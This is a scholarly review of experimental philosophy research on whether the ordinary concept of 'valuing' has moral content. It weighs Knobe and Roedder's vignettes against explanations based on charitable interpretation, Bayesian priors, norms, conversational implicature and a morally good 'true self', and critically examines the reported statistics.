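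None of the five features is necessary or sufficient for valuing something. Kauppinen observes that people have no trouble attributing reprehensible values to Hitler, so a thing doesn't have to be good for someone to value it. Famine relief is good, but not everyone values it. The proposal implies only that observers need somewhat more psychological evidence to attribute a bad value than a good one. It also keeps the belief and the second-order desire that Smith and Lewis thought essential, but lets other features outweigh them.

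The stories in the 2006 draft score as follows on the five features. Each column concerns the thing that the agent's rejected feelings favor.

| Feature | George and equality | George and discrimination | Susan and refraining, read by Mormons | Susan and refraining, read in the park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it is good | No | No | No | No |
| Has motivation to promote it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
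| Feels guilt on its side | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wants to desire it | No | No | No | No |
| Observers think it morally good | Yes | No | Yes | No (neutral) |
| Observers say the agent values it | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Both Georges have two of the four psychological features of valuing and lack the other two. Kauppinen describes the moral feature as something like a tie-breaker, which fits the Georges well. But it doesn't fit Susan, because the Mormons said she valued refraining even though she lacks three of the four psychological features.

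In a simple model, each feature has a fixed weight, and observers say "she values it" when the weights of the features present add up to at least a threshold, *t*. Let *g*, *m* and *e* be the weights of guilt, motivation and moral goodness. The Mormons' verdict on Susan requires that *g* + *e* ≥ *t*, and the verdict on the George who feels a pull toward discrimination requires that *g* + *m* < *t*. Therefore *e* > *m*, so in this model goodness counts for more than the agent's own motivation.

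This is only an illustration, and the conclusion can be avoided in several ways. Badness might count against attributing a value, so that discrimination falls short partly because it is bad. The Mormons might have a lower threshold, or they might read Susan's guilt as a kind of motivation to refrain. Kauppinen also suggests that the criteria, or their weights, could vary with the kind of valuing. Guilt seems important when a person judges that she morally ought to do something, but it would be odd to expect much guilt from someone who thinks it best to wash the car and doesn't bother.

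He may well be right, but if the weights can change from case to case, the proposal is hard to refute, because some set of weights will fit almost any pattern of answers. Knobe and Roedder's experiments don't help much here, because they hold the stated psychological features fixed and vary the moral one, either by changing the object or by changing the readers. If participants really do think that the man who rejects equality values it, then the belief and the second-order desire aren't necessary for valuing. But the experiments don't show how much guilt or motivation contributes. To find that out, researchers would have to add and remove each feature separately while keeping the object the same, and then test whether the estimated weights predict people's answers to new stories.

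Removing guilt from the Jim stories was an accidental step in this direction. Without guilt, only one of the four psychological features supports saying that the Jim among racists values equality. If the proposal is right, agreement should be lower for this Jim than it was for George, other things being equal.

The proposal also predicts that observers will more readily say that an egalitarian values equality than that a racist values discrimination, when each man believes in his value and wants to be moved by it. The two men have the same psychological features of valuing, but only the egalitarian has the moral feature as well. The difference might be hard to detect, because both men could be well past the threshold for valuing.

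### Moral judgment in the rest of folk psychology

Kauppinen places the valuing experiments in Knobe's broader project on folk psychology, the ordinary understanding of minds and actions. Knobe argues that moral considerations are part of the basic capacities behind this understanding. By contrast, researchers have often compared folk psychology to a science. On that view, people work out what others believe and want much as scientists develop theories, and their moral opinions have no proper part in the process.

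His best-known example concerns the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells him that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as he can get. They start the program, and it harms the environment. Most participants say that he harmed the environment intentionally. In another version, "help" replaces "harm" throughout. The chairman is just as indifferent, but most participants say that he helped the environment unintentionally.

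Other researchers have replicated the finding among Hindi speakers and, with a simpler story, among four-year-olds. David Tannenbaum and colleagues found that participants who disagreed about the morality of harming the environment also disagreed about whether the chairman acted intentionally, much as the two groups disagreed about Susan.

Knobe argues that intentional action isn't the only concept in which morality plays a role. He is answering an objection he takes especially seriously, which is that good theories of concepts such as deciding and wanting give morality no role, so intentional action is unlikely to be the one exception. Participants also agree that the chairman decided to harm the environment and disagree that he decided to help it, and similar differences appear for "desire", "in favor of" and "advocating". With "intended", the answers shift so far toward disagreement that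 participants on the whole don't agree in either version. So the verb can determine whether participants give opposite answers in the two versions or only deny one more strongly than the other, which is another reason to want the original averages for "values".

Valuing adds another concept to Knobe's list, but the effect runs in the opposite direction. Observers are more willing to say that the chairman was in favor of harming the environment than that he was in favor of helping it. With George, they are more willing to attribute the good attitude. A simple tendency to think well or badly of people would not produce both results. The difference may come from the cases, since the chairman doesn't care about the side effect either way, while George feels a pull and resists it. Knobe's general thesis allows for both patterns but doesn't predict which way the answers about valuing would go.

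Moral judgment also does not affect all psychological concepts in the same way. In *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)*, Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe compared pairs of concepts that seem closely related. In one experiment, participants were more willing to call a contented woman happy if she had a loving family and worthwhile projects than if she cared only about parties and status. When the woman felt terrible all the time, the quality of her life did not significantly affect whether they called her unhappy. Similarly, participants were more willing to say that a woman loved her boyfriend if he was kind and attractive than if he was cruel and unattractive, but they were no more willing to say that she felt lust for him.

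To study valuing, Phillips and colleagues used Google to find passages saying that "he values" or "she values" something, and others saying that he or she "thinks" something "is good". Two raters judged that the writer seemed to regard the thing as good in 93 percent of the "values" passages and 40 percent of the "thinks" passages. The 40 percent figure was not significantly different from chance.

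This evidence is useful because nobody wrote the passages for an experiment, and it avoids the leading phrase "despite his conscious beliefs". But the people in the passages differ psychologically, a drawback the vignettes don't have. If most people value mostly good things, then most true sentences about what someone values will mention good things, whether or not goodness is part of the concept. Writers may also choose "thinks it is good" to distance themselves from an opinion. And if the raters could see the verb, "values" may itself have sounded approving to them. The study therefore supports a link between the word and the writer's approval, but it doesn't show that the approval affects whether the sentence is true.

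Knobe's general thesis could be correct even if the cluster proposal is wrong. The capacities he has in mind plausibly include inferring from limited evidence what someone believes and feels. Moral judgment might influence that inference, as in a mediation explanation, while the concept of valuing itself remains descriptive. Kauppinen thinks that something like this happens, and Chad Gonnerman also looks for the explanation in how observers infer other people's mental states. At the end of the 2006 draft, Knobe and Roedder themselves wondered whether moral considerations really play any role in the concept, and they invited other hypotheses.

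## The view that observers use a descriptive concept but interpret the agent selectively

Kauppinen explains the valuing asymmetry by how observers imagine the rest of the agent's mind. They use their own values to infer what she is like, and then judge what she values on that basis. If he is right, their concept of valuing can be purely descriptive.

### Where moral opinion enters

Knobe and Roedder's argument depends on the two Georges being psychologically alike. Kauppinen replies that each story mentions only four of George's attitudes, and participants judge the whole man they imagine. An observer who thinks equality is good may suppose that George has other attitudes that favor it, such as sympathy for people of other races, and conclude from them that he values equality. This is a mediation explanation, because her moral opinion changes her answer only by changing what she believes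 about George.

Kauppinen concludes that the experiments give us no reason to think the ordinary concept of valuing has moral content, because people who used a descriptive concept and interpreted the agent selectively would give the same answers. He doesn't claim to have shown that the concept has no moral content.

### How observers fill in a mind

Kauppinen describes that style of interpretation with two principles, both of which he associates with the philosopher Donald Davidson. The first, modest holism, is that we never attribute a belief or desire by itself. If we think someone believes there is a tree in the garden, we also take her to believe that something solid, living and rooted in the ground is there. The second, the principle of charity, is that we should attribute attitudes that fit together and suit the person's circumstances, as far as the evidence allows. In Davidson's words,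 we try to make her "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

Kauppinen gives the example of an acquaintance, Jonathan, who thinks President George W. Bush is doing a great job. Kauppinen finds this odd, so he first supposes that Jonathan has some facts wrong, and perhaps believes that tax cuts for the rich eventually benefit everyone else. If Jonathan turns out to be well informed, Kauppinen supposes that he has questionable values, for instance that an American president should look after only Americans. Kauppinen considers that Jonathan may be irrational, or may not really believe what he says, only if Jonathan is also a proud liberal. At each stage Kauppinen prefers the mildest explanation available, and would rather not think that Jonathan believes God guides Bush or sees something good in bombing civilians.

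Kauppinen gives two reasons to expect ordinary people to interpret each other this way. One is that we couldn't understand someone at all if she didn't mostly respond to what we regard as reasons. The other is that charitable guesses are usually correct. Almost anyone you meet knows that it's wrong to kick a man on the ground. Similarly, Kauppinen thinks a normal person who has dealt face to face with people of other races will probably recognize that they matter morally. He makes exceptions for people who meet only under dehumanizing conditions and for people who repress what they know, and he admits that history is full of both.

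The first reason gives charity much less support in the race cases than it seems to, because a thoroughgoing racist can be coherent and we can understand him perfectly well. So the expectation that George really cares about equality has to rest mostly on the second reason, which is a claim about how common decent values are.

### The two Georges

Charity can influence the verdicts on the Georges because both men are in conflict. Kauppinen thinks that people normally feel guilty when they fail to do what they believe they ought to do, so a man who feels guilty for doing what he believes he ought to do is puzzling. Observers resolve this by deciding which of his attitudes belong with the rest of his mind, and when they have a choice, they prefer the good ones.

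Observers can easily imagine how the George who lives among racists came to feel as he does. Perhaps he got to know people of other races, noticed that they suffered as he would, and became uneasy about what he had been taught. People who lose faith in a bad doctrine often feel uneasy, then guilty, before they openly doubt it. Observers can therefore see George as partway through a change of mind, as Arpaly sees Huckleberry Finn. They will also expect him to resist losing his egalitarian feelings, although he says he wants to be rid of them. Kauppinen suggests that we could describe this as a third-order desire to stop wishing he didn't have those feelings.

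Observers don't think of such a history for the George who lives among egalitarians, so his guilt looks to them like a malfunction. They imagine that it has little to do with his plans, how he votes, whom he blames, or how he treats the people he knows. Kauppinen admits that one could invent a history that makes sense of the guilt, such as a secret neo-Nazi group arranging things so that George keeps seeing well-meaning egalitarians cause misery. But readers are unlikely to think of that.

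On Kauppinen's account, then, observers conclude that both men value racial equality. They agree with the test sentence in one story and disagree in the other because it mentions equality in one and discrimination in the other. Knobe and Roedder didn't ask whether the George among racists really values the advancement of his own race. Kauppinen's account implies that observers should deny this if they resolve the conflict in favor of equality, whereas the cluster proposal allows him to value both.

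One difficulty is that Newman and colleagues also found the asymmetry with the Jim stories, where there is no guilt to explain. A person can coherently disapprove of an urge and sometimes give in to it, whichever way the urge points, as most dieters do. If observers reinterpret Jim anyway, they can't be doing it mainly to avoid seeing him as irrational. They must expect fairly strongly that people love the good, and keep expecting it even though Jim says he finds his racist neighbors more or less correct.

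### Susan's guilt

Kauppinen suggests that the two groups of readers disagree about Susan because they imagine her differently. The people in the Manhattan park would think that she had a chance to experiment and think for herself at college, and that she learned something there. They would see her guilt as left over from childhood, perhaps with some nervousness about sex. The Mormons would suppose that her friends and liberal professors had led her astray, and that her new opinions would fade once she was away from them. They might also imagine that she dislikes promiscuity, worries about men taking advantage of girls, and finds the idea of a traditional wedding night romantic. Her guilt would then seem to express what she cares about.

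The people in the park thought that refraining from sex was morally neutral, so wanting to see Susan as a lover of the good gave them little reason to decide either way. But charity also involves seeing her as a believer of truths. They presumably agreed with her that premarital sex is acceptable, and people tend to explain a belief they share as something the believer found out.

The Mormons had to go much further beyond the story, in which Susan's guilt is the only evidence that she values refraining. Kauppinen concedes that reading her this way may take "some wishful thinking", which weakens his claim that charity is a sound principle of interpretation, at least here. If readers have to set aside most of what a story tells them about a person, they are probably misreading it. Their concept of valuing might still be descriptive, but this would then be a distortion explanation of their answers.

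### Asking about what the story leaves out

Kauppinen proposed testing his account by asking participants about attitudes that the stories don't mention. For example, they would say whether George probably feels bad when he sees someone in serious pain, thinks that making a person happy counts in favor of an action, or wants friends who share his interests, in each case regardless of the other person's race. They could also say whether he probably doubts his moral beliefs or wonders whether his guilt is reasonable.

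He predicts that participants who agree with statements like these will be more likely to say that George values racial equality. He also predicts that participants in general will tend to agree with the statements in both versions of the story, even though George's beliefs and guilt differ between the two.

The first prediction wouldn't distinguish his account from the cluster proposal. Knobe and Roedder also think that psychological features count toward valuing, so they too should expect people who imagine a more sympathetic George to be more likely to say that he values equality. The order of inference is also uncertain, because a participant may first decide that George values equality and then infer that other people's pain upsets him.

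If the second prediction is correct, average agreement with the statements could be much the same for both Georges, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that participants had imagined no relevant difference between them. But the sympathetic attitudes support one George's urge and the other's conscious belief. The relevant measure is whether the attitudes participants imagine support the particular thing the test sentence names. Newman and colleagues asked how far Jim's beliefs and feelings drew him toward that thing, and the ratings hardly differed between the stories. However, the stories state those attitudes outright, and Kauppinen's account concerns unstated ones.

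Kauppinen doubts that any fixed list of questions would work very well, since people may imagine George quite differently. He would prefer structured interviews in which participants describe how they see George.

In 2008 Chad Gonnerman studied which desires and moral beliefs people attribute to others, and argued that the results undermine Knobe and Roedder's conclusion about the concept of valuing. He tentatively traced the asymmetry to biases built into how we read other people's minds. If observers' moral opinions influence which desires and beliefs they attribute, they could reach different judgments about valuing even if that concept has no moral component. Knobe could reply that this only moves the moral component into other concepts, because he thinks concepts such as desire have one too.

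Gonnerman sees a bias in how observers read minds, while Kauppinen sees good practice. Which of them is right depends partly on whether observers have good grounds for expecting people to have decent values. Kim, Park and Young (2020) reexamined several phenomena that psychologists usually treat as biased thinking, and considered cases compatible with rationally preserving a prior belief, meaning one held before new evidence came in. An observer with good reason to think well of people shouldn't give up that opinion because of one ambiguous story.

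### How much prior beliefs can explain

A calculation with invented numbers shows how prior beliefs alone could create an asymmetry. Before hearing anything about a particular man, an observer thinks there is a 0.8 probability that he values racial equality and a 0.1 probability that he values racial discrimination. Then she learns about his urge, his contrary belief and his wish to be rid of the urge. Suppose that, in both stories, this evidence as a whole halves the odds that he values what the urge favors.

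| What the observer is judging | Prior probability | Prior odds | Odds after the evidence | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He values equality | 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| He values discrimination | 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 18 | 0.05 |
| He values equality, given that he lives among racists | 0.2 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 8 | 0.11 |

The first two rows show the same pattern as the experiments. The observer thinks that one man probably values equality and that the other almost certainly doesn't value discrimination, even though she treats the evidence the same way in both cases and uses a purely descriptive concept.

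But the prior of 0.8 in the first row is far too high for a man who grew up in this society, because in the story most people in his culture are extremely racist. If the observer lowers it to 0.2, she ends up at 0.11, and she should deny that either man values what his urge favors. With evidence that halves the odds, she needs a prior above two thirds to conclude that he probably values equality. An explanation based only on priors therefore requires observers to discount the information about his culture.

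Observers might interpret an agent selectively if they think well of people in general. Participants in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* rated how good and how bad other people's true selves are, meaning what they are like deep down. The average ratings were 71.8 for good and 27.2 for bad. This suggests that people generally expect others to be good deep down, but it doesn't show that they still expect this of someone after learning that he was raised among racists and mostly agrees with them.

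Some evidence suggests that observers do pay attention to social surroundings. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) reports that participants gave significantly different estimates of what a person was likely to desire depending on whether they assumed there was a rule that people should return their trays after eating. A rule about trays is very different from a racist society, but someone who takes such a rule into account would presumably also notice that nearly everyone around Jim is a racist.

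It's also possible that observers make little use of any priors. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), participants rated statements about what an agent believed. Some statements were true in more possible situations than others and so were more likely from the start, but participants didn't seem to take this into account. The researchers suggest that people say someone believes a thing only when they have evidence that the person believes it. If people treat values the same way, neither the 0.8 nor the 0.2 has much influence, and the asymmetry must come from how observers weigh the evidence in the stories.

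### What breaking a norm reveals

In *Norms inform mental state ascriptions* (2010), Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo give an account of this kind for the chairman who harms or helps the environment. They argue that we learn more about a person's mind from behavior that breaks a norm than from behavior that follows one. We don't conclude that a graduation speaker loves black gowns, because the occasion explains the gown, but someone who wears one in a café must have her own reason. Similarly, a chairman who goes ahead despite the harm shows that he ranks profit above the environment, but if his program happens to help the environment, we can't tell how he ranks the two. Uttich and Lombrozo describe the influence of moral judgment as "evidential, not constitutive", which is also Kauppinen's position on valuing.

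In their first experiment, 300 students each read one story in which an agent brings about a side effect he foresees. In some stories, the side effect had a 25 percent chance of happening, and the accepted standard allowed a risk of either less than 5 percent or less than 45 percent. Participants found it more appropriate to say that the agent caused the side effect intentionally when he broke the standard, although the action and the outcome were the same. The effect was similar when the standard was only a convention about the color of a product.

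A stated standard might teach participants what to regard as bad. So in a second experiment, Uttich and Lombrozo used side effects that people already had strong moral opinions about and set the stories among superheroes or supervillains. The supervillains were supposed to look for every opportunity to cause harm. In the supervillain story, participants were more willing to call a side effect intentional when it was helpful, the reverse of the usual pattern. They didn't discount the society's norms, even though those norms were the opposite of their own. This counts against the version of the inference account that relies on a prior of 0.8, although the supervillain story emphasized its norms far more than the stories about Jim did.

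A third experiment tested whether people learn more about an agent when he breaks a norm. Participants predicted what the agent would do in future, and their predictions differed more from a baseline when he had broken a norm. The difference was clear for a company's chief executive and weak for a doctor.

Later tests of the account have had mixed results. In *Testing the rational scientist model of the side-effect effect*, Papadopoulos used psychiatric labels to change which norms participants applied to an agent. The results of the first series of studies were contrary to the prediction.

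Even if Uttich and Lombrozo are right about intentional action, their explanation doesn't carry over directly to valuing. Each Jim sometimes acts against the norms of his own society, so if observers apply local norms, his behavior should be equally revealing in both stories, and there should be no asymmetry. If observers apply their own norms, only the Jim who fosters discrimination breaks one, so his behavior should reveal more about him. Yet observers are less willing to say that he values discrimination than that the other Jim values equality.

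A difference in how the two urges are best explained might rescue the inference account. People can pick up a prejudice from relatives, television or fear of strangers, and still feel it long after they have rejected it, so a racial bias is weak evidence of what someone values. A man who grew up among extreme racists has fewer ways of acquiring a pull toward equality, and the most obvious is that he cares about the people his neighbors mistreat. His urge is stronger evidence, partly because of the culture he grew up in. In the calculation above, an observer who starts at 0.2 will reach 0.5, without ignoring anything in the story, if the evidence multiplies the odds by four instead of halving them.

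On this version, observers need no special preference for good values. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025) investigates the hypothesis that people attribute the beliefs that best explain what someone does. It measures how well a belief explains behavior by its accuracy, informativeness and causal relevance to the person's actions, none of which is a moral standard. The model concerns beliefs, but an observer could choose among possible values in the same way. She would credit Jim with valuing equality because that best explains his urge. She should then be just as ready to credit someone with a bad value when that best explains an urge he disowns.

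It's less clear that this can explain the disagreement about Susan. The two groups would have to disagree about what usually causes guilt like hers, and in that case the Mormons' view that refraining is good might make no difference.

### Whether the word "values" conveys approval

Another explanation that keeps the concept descriptive is that participants are reluctant to *say* certain things. Kauppinen reports that Jason D'Cruz and Teemu Toppinen independently suggested something like this. Saying that someone "values" a thing may convey approval of the thing or the person, even though the sentence does not strictly mean that. Philosophers call this a conversational implicature. For example, if you tell a friend that some of the guests have left, she will assume that others are still there. Participants might think that George does value racial discrimination, in the descriptive sense,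 but disagree with the sentence because agreeing would sound like praise.

Kauppinen didn't pursue this explanation, because speakers can cancel an implicature. For example, you can say "Some of the guests have left, and in fact all of them have" without contradicting yourself. Similarly, researchers could remind participants before the test that Hitler did value a world without Jews, though we want nothing to do with his values. If the asymmetry came from an unwanted suggestion of approval, it should then shrink considerably. Kauppinen expected it to remain, but he had no data from such a test.

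Hitler may also be a poor choice of reminder. He pursued his aims with conviction for years, and compared with that, George's unwanted pull toward discrimination looks like hardly any evidence of valuing. Participants might become even less willing to say that George values discrimination, for reasons unrelated to approval. It would be safer to tell them that a person can value something terrible, and that agreeing that George values discrimination doesn't mean approving of it.

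The pragmatic account also explains only part of what Knobe and Roedder found. It explains why participants might not say that George values discrimination, but not why they would think that the other George, who believes in discrimination and wants his egalitarian feelings to stop, values equality. Approving of equality might make them comfortable saying that he values it, but they would still need some reason to think it true.

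## The view that people assume a morally good true self

George Newman, Julian De Freitas and Joshua Knobe offer an explanation for both stories about Jim. It relies on the common idea that everyone has a true self beneath more superficial traits and urges. Newman and colleagues propose that observers expect a person's true self to be morally good, and so assume it contains whichever of the person's attitudes they themselves consider good. The more an attitude seems to belong to the true self, the more observers count it as one of the person's values. The Jim who lives among racists feels a pull toward equality, which observers think comes from his true self, so they say he values equality. The other Jim's pull toward discrimination seems more superficial to them, so they say he doesn't value discrimination.

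Either step could be true without the other. Observers might assume that people's true selves are morally good but ignore the true self when they judge what someone values. Or they might equate a person's values with what is in her true self but decide what is in it without considering morality. The evidence is considerably better for the first step than for the second.

### What observers place in the true self

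Two simpler theories would let an observer decide whether an attitude belongs to someone's true self without asking whether the attitude is good. In the first, which Newman and colleagues trace to Aristotle and Frankfurt, the true self is the reflective part of the mind, so a desire that someone rejects on reflection isn't part of it. Novelists such as André Gide have suggested the opposite, that people show who they really are when they stop reflecting and give in to their urges.

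Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested whether people's moral opinions affect which changes they attribute to someone's true self. In their first study, 130 people read about others who had changed, such as a deadbeat father who became a loving one, or the reverse. For each change, participants chose whether it came from the true self, the surface self (things the person had learned from society or others) or neither. They attributed changes for the better to the true self more often than changes for the worse. In the second study, 201 people read about changes that either liberals or conservatives tend to welcome, such as a switch from denying global warming to supporting the environment, or from atheism to religion. Each side was more inclined to attribute the changes it welcomed to the true self.

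A third study by Newman, Bloom and Knobe is closer to Jim's case because it describes a man in conflict rather than people who have changed. In one story, Mark is an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong and coaches people to resist same-sex attraction, although he is attracted to men himself. In the other, Mark is a secular humanist who believes that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable and coaches people to resist their negative feelings about it, although he has them himself. The participants, who were liberals and conservatives, each read one of the stories and said which of Mark's attitudes belonged to his true self. Faraci and Shoemaker give the percentages for the two most relevant answers, some of them rounded, in *Good Selves, True Selves*.

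| Story and answer | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Christian: only his attraction to men is his true self | 57% | 26% |
| Christian: both his attraction and his belief are | 30% | 42% |
| Humanist: only his negative feelings are his true self | 38% | 68% |
| Humanist: both his feelings and his belief are | 43% | 20% |

Liberals were more likely to say that both attitudes belonged to Mark's true self when he believed homosexuality was acceptable, and conservatives were more likely to say so when he believed it was wrong. As with the story about Susan, both groups read the same texts, so differences in wording can't explain their disagreement.

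But the percentages don't fit the idea of a good true self as neatly as they first seem to. 81 percent of liberals placed the humanist's negative feelings in his true self, alone or together with his belief, and most of them presumably thought those feelings were bad. Both liberals and conservatives tended to treat feelings as part of the true self, and their moral opinions mainly affected whether they included the belief too. In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman accept that observers sometimes think the true self is divided and includes bad impulses. This is a problem for the second step, because if observers count whatever is in the true self as a value, most of the liberals should say that the humanist's aversion to same-sex couples is one of his values. Newman, Bloom and Knobe didn't ask about that, but it would be a surprising answer.

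*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, which Shuk Ching Lee and Gilad Feldman published in 2025, repeats the first two studies with 803 American participants. It is a Registered Report, so reviewers approved the plan in advance, which left the researchers less freedom to fit their analysis to the results. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains, after setting aside the variation explained by other factors.

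| Effect | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Good versus bad change, choosing between selves | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Good versus bad change, rating scale | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Participant's politics combined with political slant of the change | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Lee and Feldman suspected that the large effects in the first study were overestimates, and they found smaller ones. The political effect, however, was much larger in their replication. On a nine-point scale, liberals gave average true-self ratings of 6.11 to the liberal changes and 4.89 to the conservative ones, while conservatives gave 5.57 to the liberal changes and 6.63 to the conservative ones. Part of the increase may come from a change in method. In 2014, everyone had to choose between "liberal" and "conservative", but Lee and Feldman let participants call themselves independent and left those people out of this comparison.

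So the first step has good support as a claim about averages. Participants still traced an average of 2.14 out of four bad changes to the true self, compared with 2.72 out of four good ones. They also didn't see bad changes as more superficial. When Lee and Feldman had them rate separately how far each change reflected the surface self, the averages for good and bad changes were almost identical, at 47.4 and 47.6 out of 100. In a story about a boss, the true-self result was reversed. His change for the worse was traced to his true self by 233 participants, and his change for the better by only 180, although the two groups were about the same size. People may suspect that a boss has other reasons for starting to behave well.

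Lee and Feldman left out the study about Mark because religion is a sensitive subject and American attitudes to it are changing quickly. They didn't ask what anyone in the stories valued, so their results provide no evidence about the second step.

### Linking the true self to valuing

To test the second step, Newman and colleagues gave 54 undergraduates the two stories about Jim and asked them Knobe and Roedder's question about what he values. The participants then rated how far Jim's feelings, his beliefs and his true self, "the person he really is deep down", were drawing him toward the same thing. The scale ran from 1 ("strongly agree") to 9 ("strongly disagree").

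| Statement | Pull toward equality | Pull toward discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Jim actually values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him toward it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him toward it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him toward it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

The stories produced clear differences in the first two ratings and no significant difference in the others. Participants clearly denied that Jim values discrimination, but they agreed only slightly that he values equality. Their average rating for equality was so close to the midpoint of 5 that, with only about 27 people in the group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

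The ratings of his beliefs suggest that participants did not take the phrase "despite his conscious beliefs" to mean that Jim unconsciously believes in equality. If they had, they should have agreed that his beliefs were drawing him toward equality, but on average they disagreed.

Newman and colleagues used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one variable's effect on another runs through a third, to connect the true self with valuing. Researchers first estimate how much switching the story changes the true-self rating. They then estimate how much the valuing rating rises with the true-self rating among people who read the same story. The indirect effect is the product of the two. For example, if switching the story changes the true-self rating by 1.5 points, and each point goes with a 0.6-point rise in the valuing rating, the indirect effect is 0.9 points.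 Researchers find the margin of error by resampling their participants many times and repeating the calculation.

Newman and colleagues found a significant indirect effect through the true self, but not through feelings or beliefs. The 95 percent interval for this effect ran from 0.12 to 1.64 points, and the total difference in valuing was 2.22 points, so the true-self ratings might account for anywhere from about a twentieth to about three quarters of the difference.

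Even a precise estimate wouldn't show which judgment came first. Newman and colleagues varied the story, so they can conclude that it affected both ratings, but they measured participants' views of the true self without varying them. A participant might decide that Jim values equality because she thinks his true self is drawn to it. She might instead first decide what he values and then adjust her view of his true self to match, and she did answer the valuing question first. Or she might hardly distinguish the two statements, since "despite his conscious beliefs, Jim actually values racial equality" already suggests something about what he is like underneath.

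Ratings differed between the stories by about 1.1 standard deviations on valuing and 0.8 on the true self, which doesn't fit the proposed order very well. If the story affected valuing only through the true self, its effect on valuing should be the smaller one, because the two ratings aren't perfectly correlated. The larger effect on valuing would make more sense if observers judged valuing first, or if moral opinion also affected valuing by another route. But the true-self question might just be a noisier measure, and with 54 participants the difference between the two effects may be due to chance.

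### Happiness, weakness of will, and blame

Newman and colleagues think the valuing asymmetry is one of several effects with the same cause. They tested three of the others in the same way, using stories other researchers had written for other purposes so that they couldn't choose material to suit their theory.

One of them is Phillips and colleagues' finding about happiness. Among 161 participants, the average happiness rating was 6.25 out of 7 for contented characters who were good, such as a nurse who helps her patients, and 5.21 for those who were bad, such as a nurse who poisons them. Participants were also more inclined to think that the bad characters felt differently deep down. Newman and colleagues also asked for a moral judgment, and the data fitted better with moral judgments influencing beliefs about the true self than with the reverse. But that comparison doesn't show whether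 beliefs about the true self come before judgments of happiness.

Another effect concerns weakness of will. In one version of a story, an assassin named John resolves to stop killing, but is tempted by the money and kills again. In the other, he resolves to keep killing, but stops because he feels that it's wrong. He acts against his own decision in both versions, but participants agreed that he was weak-willed when he killed, but not when he stopped. They also thought that he went against his true self more when he killed. Even so, they mostly disagreed that killing went against his true self, although he had just decided that he ought to stop (the average was 3.42 on a nine-point scale where 9 was full agreement). If people believed that everyone's true self is morally good, they should have agreed. Perhaps a career as an assassin is strong enough evidence to override that belief.

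People also blame a man less for smashing a car window if he is overcome with rage, but they praise him almost as much for handing over his coat if he is overcome with sympathy. Newman and colleagues found this pattern only weakly among 327 participants (*p* = .08). Participants rated bad actions as reflecting the true self less when they were impulsive, but impulsiveness made almost no difference for good ones. These ratings helped to explain the pattern, but ratings of how much the agent wanted to have his impulse, a second-order desire, did not.

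### An agent who is evil deep down

Newman and colleagues tried to change what observers believed about the true self, because measuring more judgments wouldn't settle the question of order. They told 570 people about a man named John. Some read that he sometimes did good things but was fundamentally evil, with no compassion for anyone. In this version, he was confused in his twenties and spent his time with kind-hearted people, then pursued evil in every way he could. The others read the opposite, that he was fundamentally good but spent time with callous people for a while. Everyone then read one of the stories from the earlier experiments, presented as an episode from John's twenties.

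To test judgments about valuing, the researchers used the story in which the agent believes in equality but feels an unwanted pull toward discrimination. If observers count whatever is in the true self as a value, they should be more willing to say that the evil John values discrimination.

Across all four kinds of judgment combined, making John evil had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction (*p* = .003). The effect was 0.53 standard deviations for happiness, 0.35 for blame, 0.16 for weakness of will and 0.10 for valuing. The effect on valuing would be about a fifth of a point on the nine-point scale.

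Newman and colleagues found no significant difference among the four effects, and they treat the overall result as direct evidence that beliefs about the true self cause all four asymmetries. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that the effects are equal. If the groups were about the same size, roughly 140 people answered the valuing question, which gives a 95 percent interval of about −0.23 to 0.43 standard deviations for the effect on valuing. That effect could therefore be moderate or zero, though it appears to be much smaller than the asymmetry itself, which was about 1.1 standard deviations in the first experiment.

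A weak manipulation is unlikely to explain this. When the researchers checked the manipulation by asking participants how good or evil John's true self was, the two groups' averages were almost four points apart on a seven-point scale. (The printed averages make sense only if the paper has the ends of the scale reversed.) Participants might still have repeated what they had just read without fully believing it.

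Newman and colleagues themselves suggest that the effects were modest because people keep looking for some good even in a man described as evil, as audiences do with Milton's Satan or Darth Vader. Strohminger and colleagues add that people more readily see a true self as good when told nothing about it than as bad when told that it is bad. The experiment couldn't compare the two directly because all participants were told something about John's true self. Also, crediting the evil John with some remaining goodness should have weakened all four effects, so it doesn't explain why the same paragraph had five times as much effect on happiness as on valuing.

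The valuing story itself could explain this result. The evil John has no compassion for anyone, so an observer might accept that he is evil to the core and still see no reason to think he values racial discrimination in particular. In the story, he also believes he ought to advance everyone's interests equally, which is hard to reconcile with having no concern for other people. And if participants are reluctant to say that anyone "values racial discrimination", learning that John is evil may not change their answers much. A description of John as having despised other races all his life would have fit the story better.

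The experiment adds almost no support for the true-self explanation of the valuing asymmetry, though it doesn't refute it. The case for that explanation still rests mainly on the correlation among the 54 undergraduates. The evidence is better for happiness, where the experiment also counts against the pragmatic explanation that people avoid the word "happy" because it conveys approval. If that were the reason, people should be especially unwilling to use the word for an evil man living badly, but they used it more readily for him than for a good man living the same way. Newman and colleagues can't make the same argument about valuing, because the effect there was only 0.10.

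### Giving people the benefit of the doubt

Some philosophers of responsibility think a person deserves praise or blame for an action only if it expresses her true self, which they often call her deep self. They disagree about whether the deep self consists of judgments, desires, or things the person cares about, but they usually assume that the moral quality of an action doesn't affect whether it expresses that self. If Newman and colleagues are right, ordinary people don't share this assumption. Faraci and Shoemaker accept that judgments about the true self influence praise and blame, but they doubt that observers generally expect the true self to be good.

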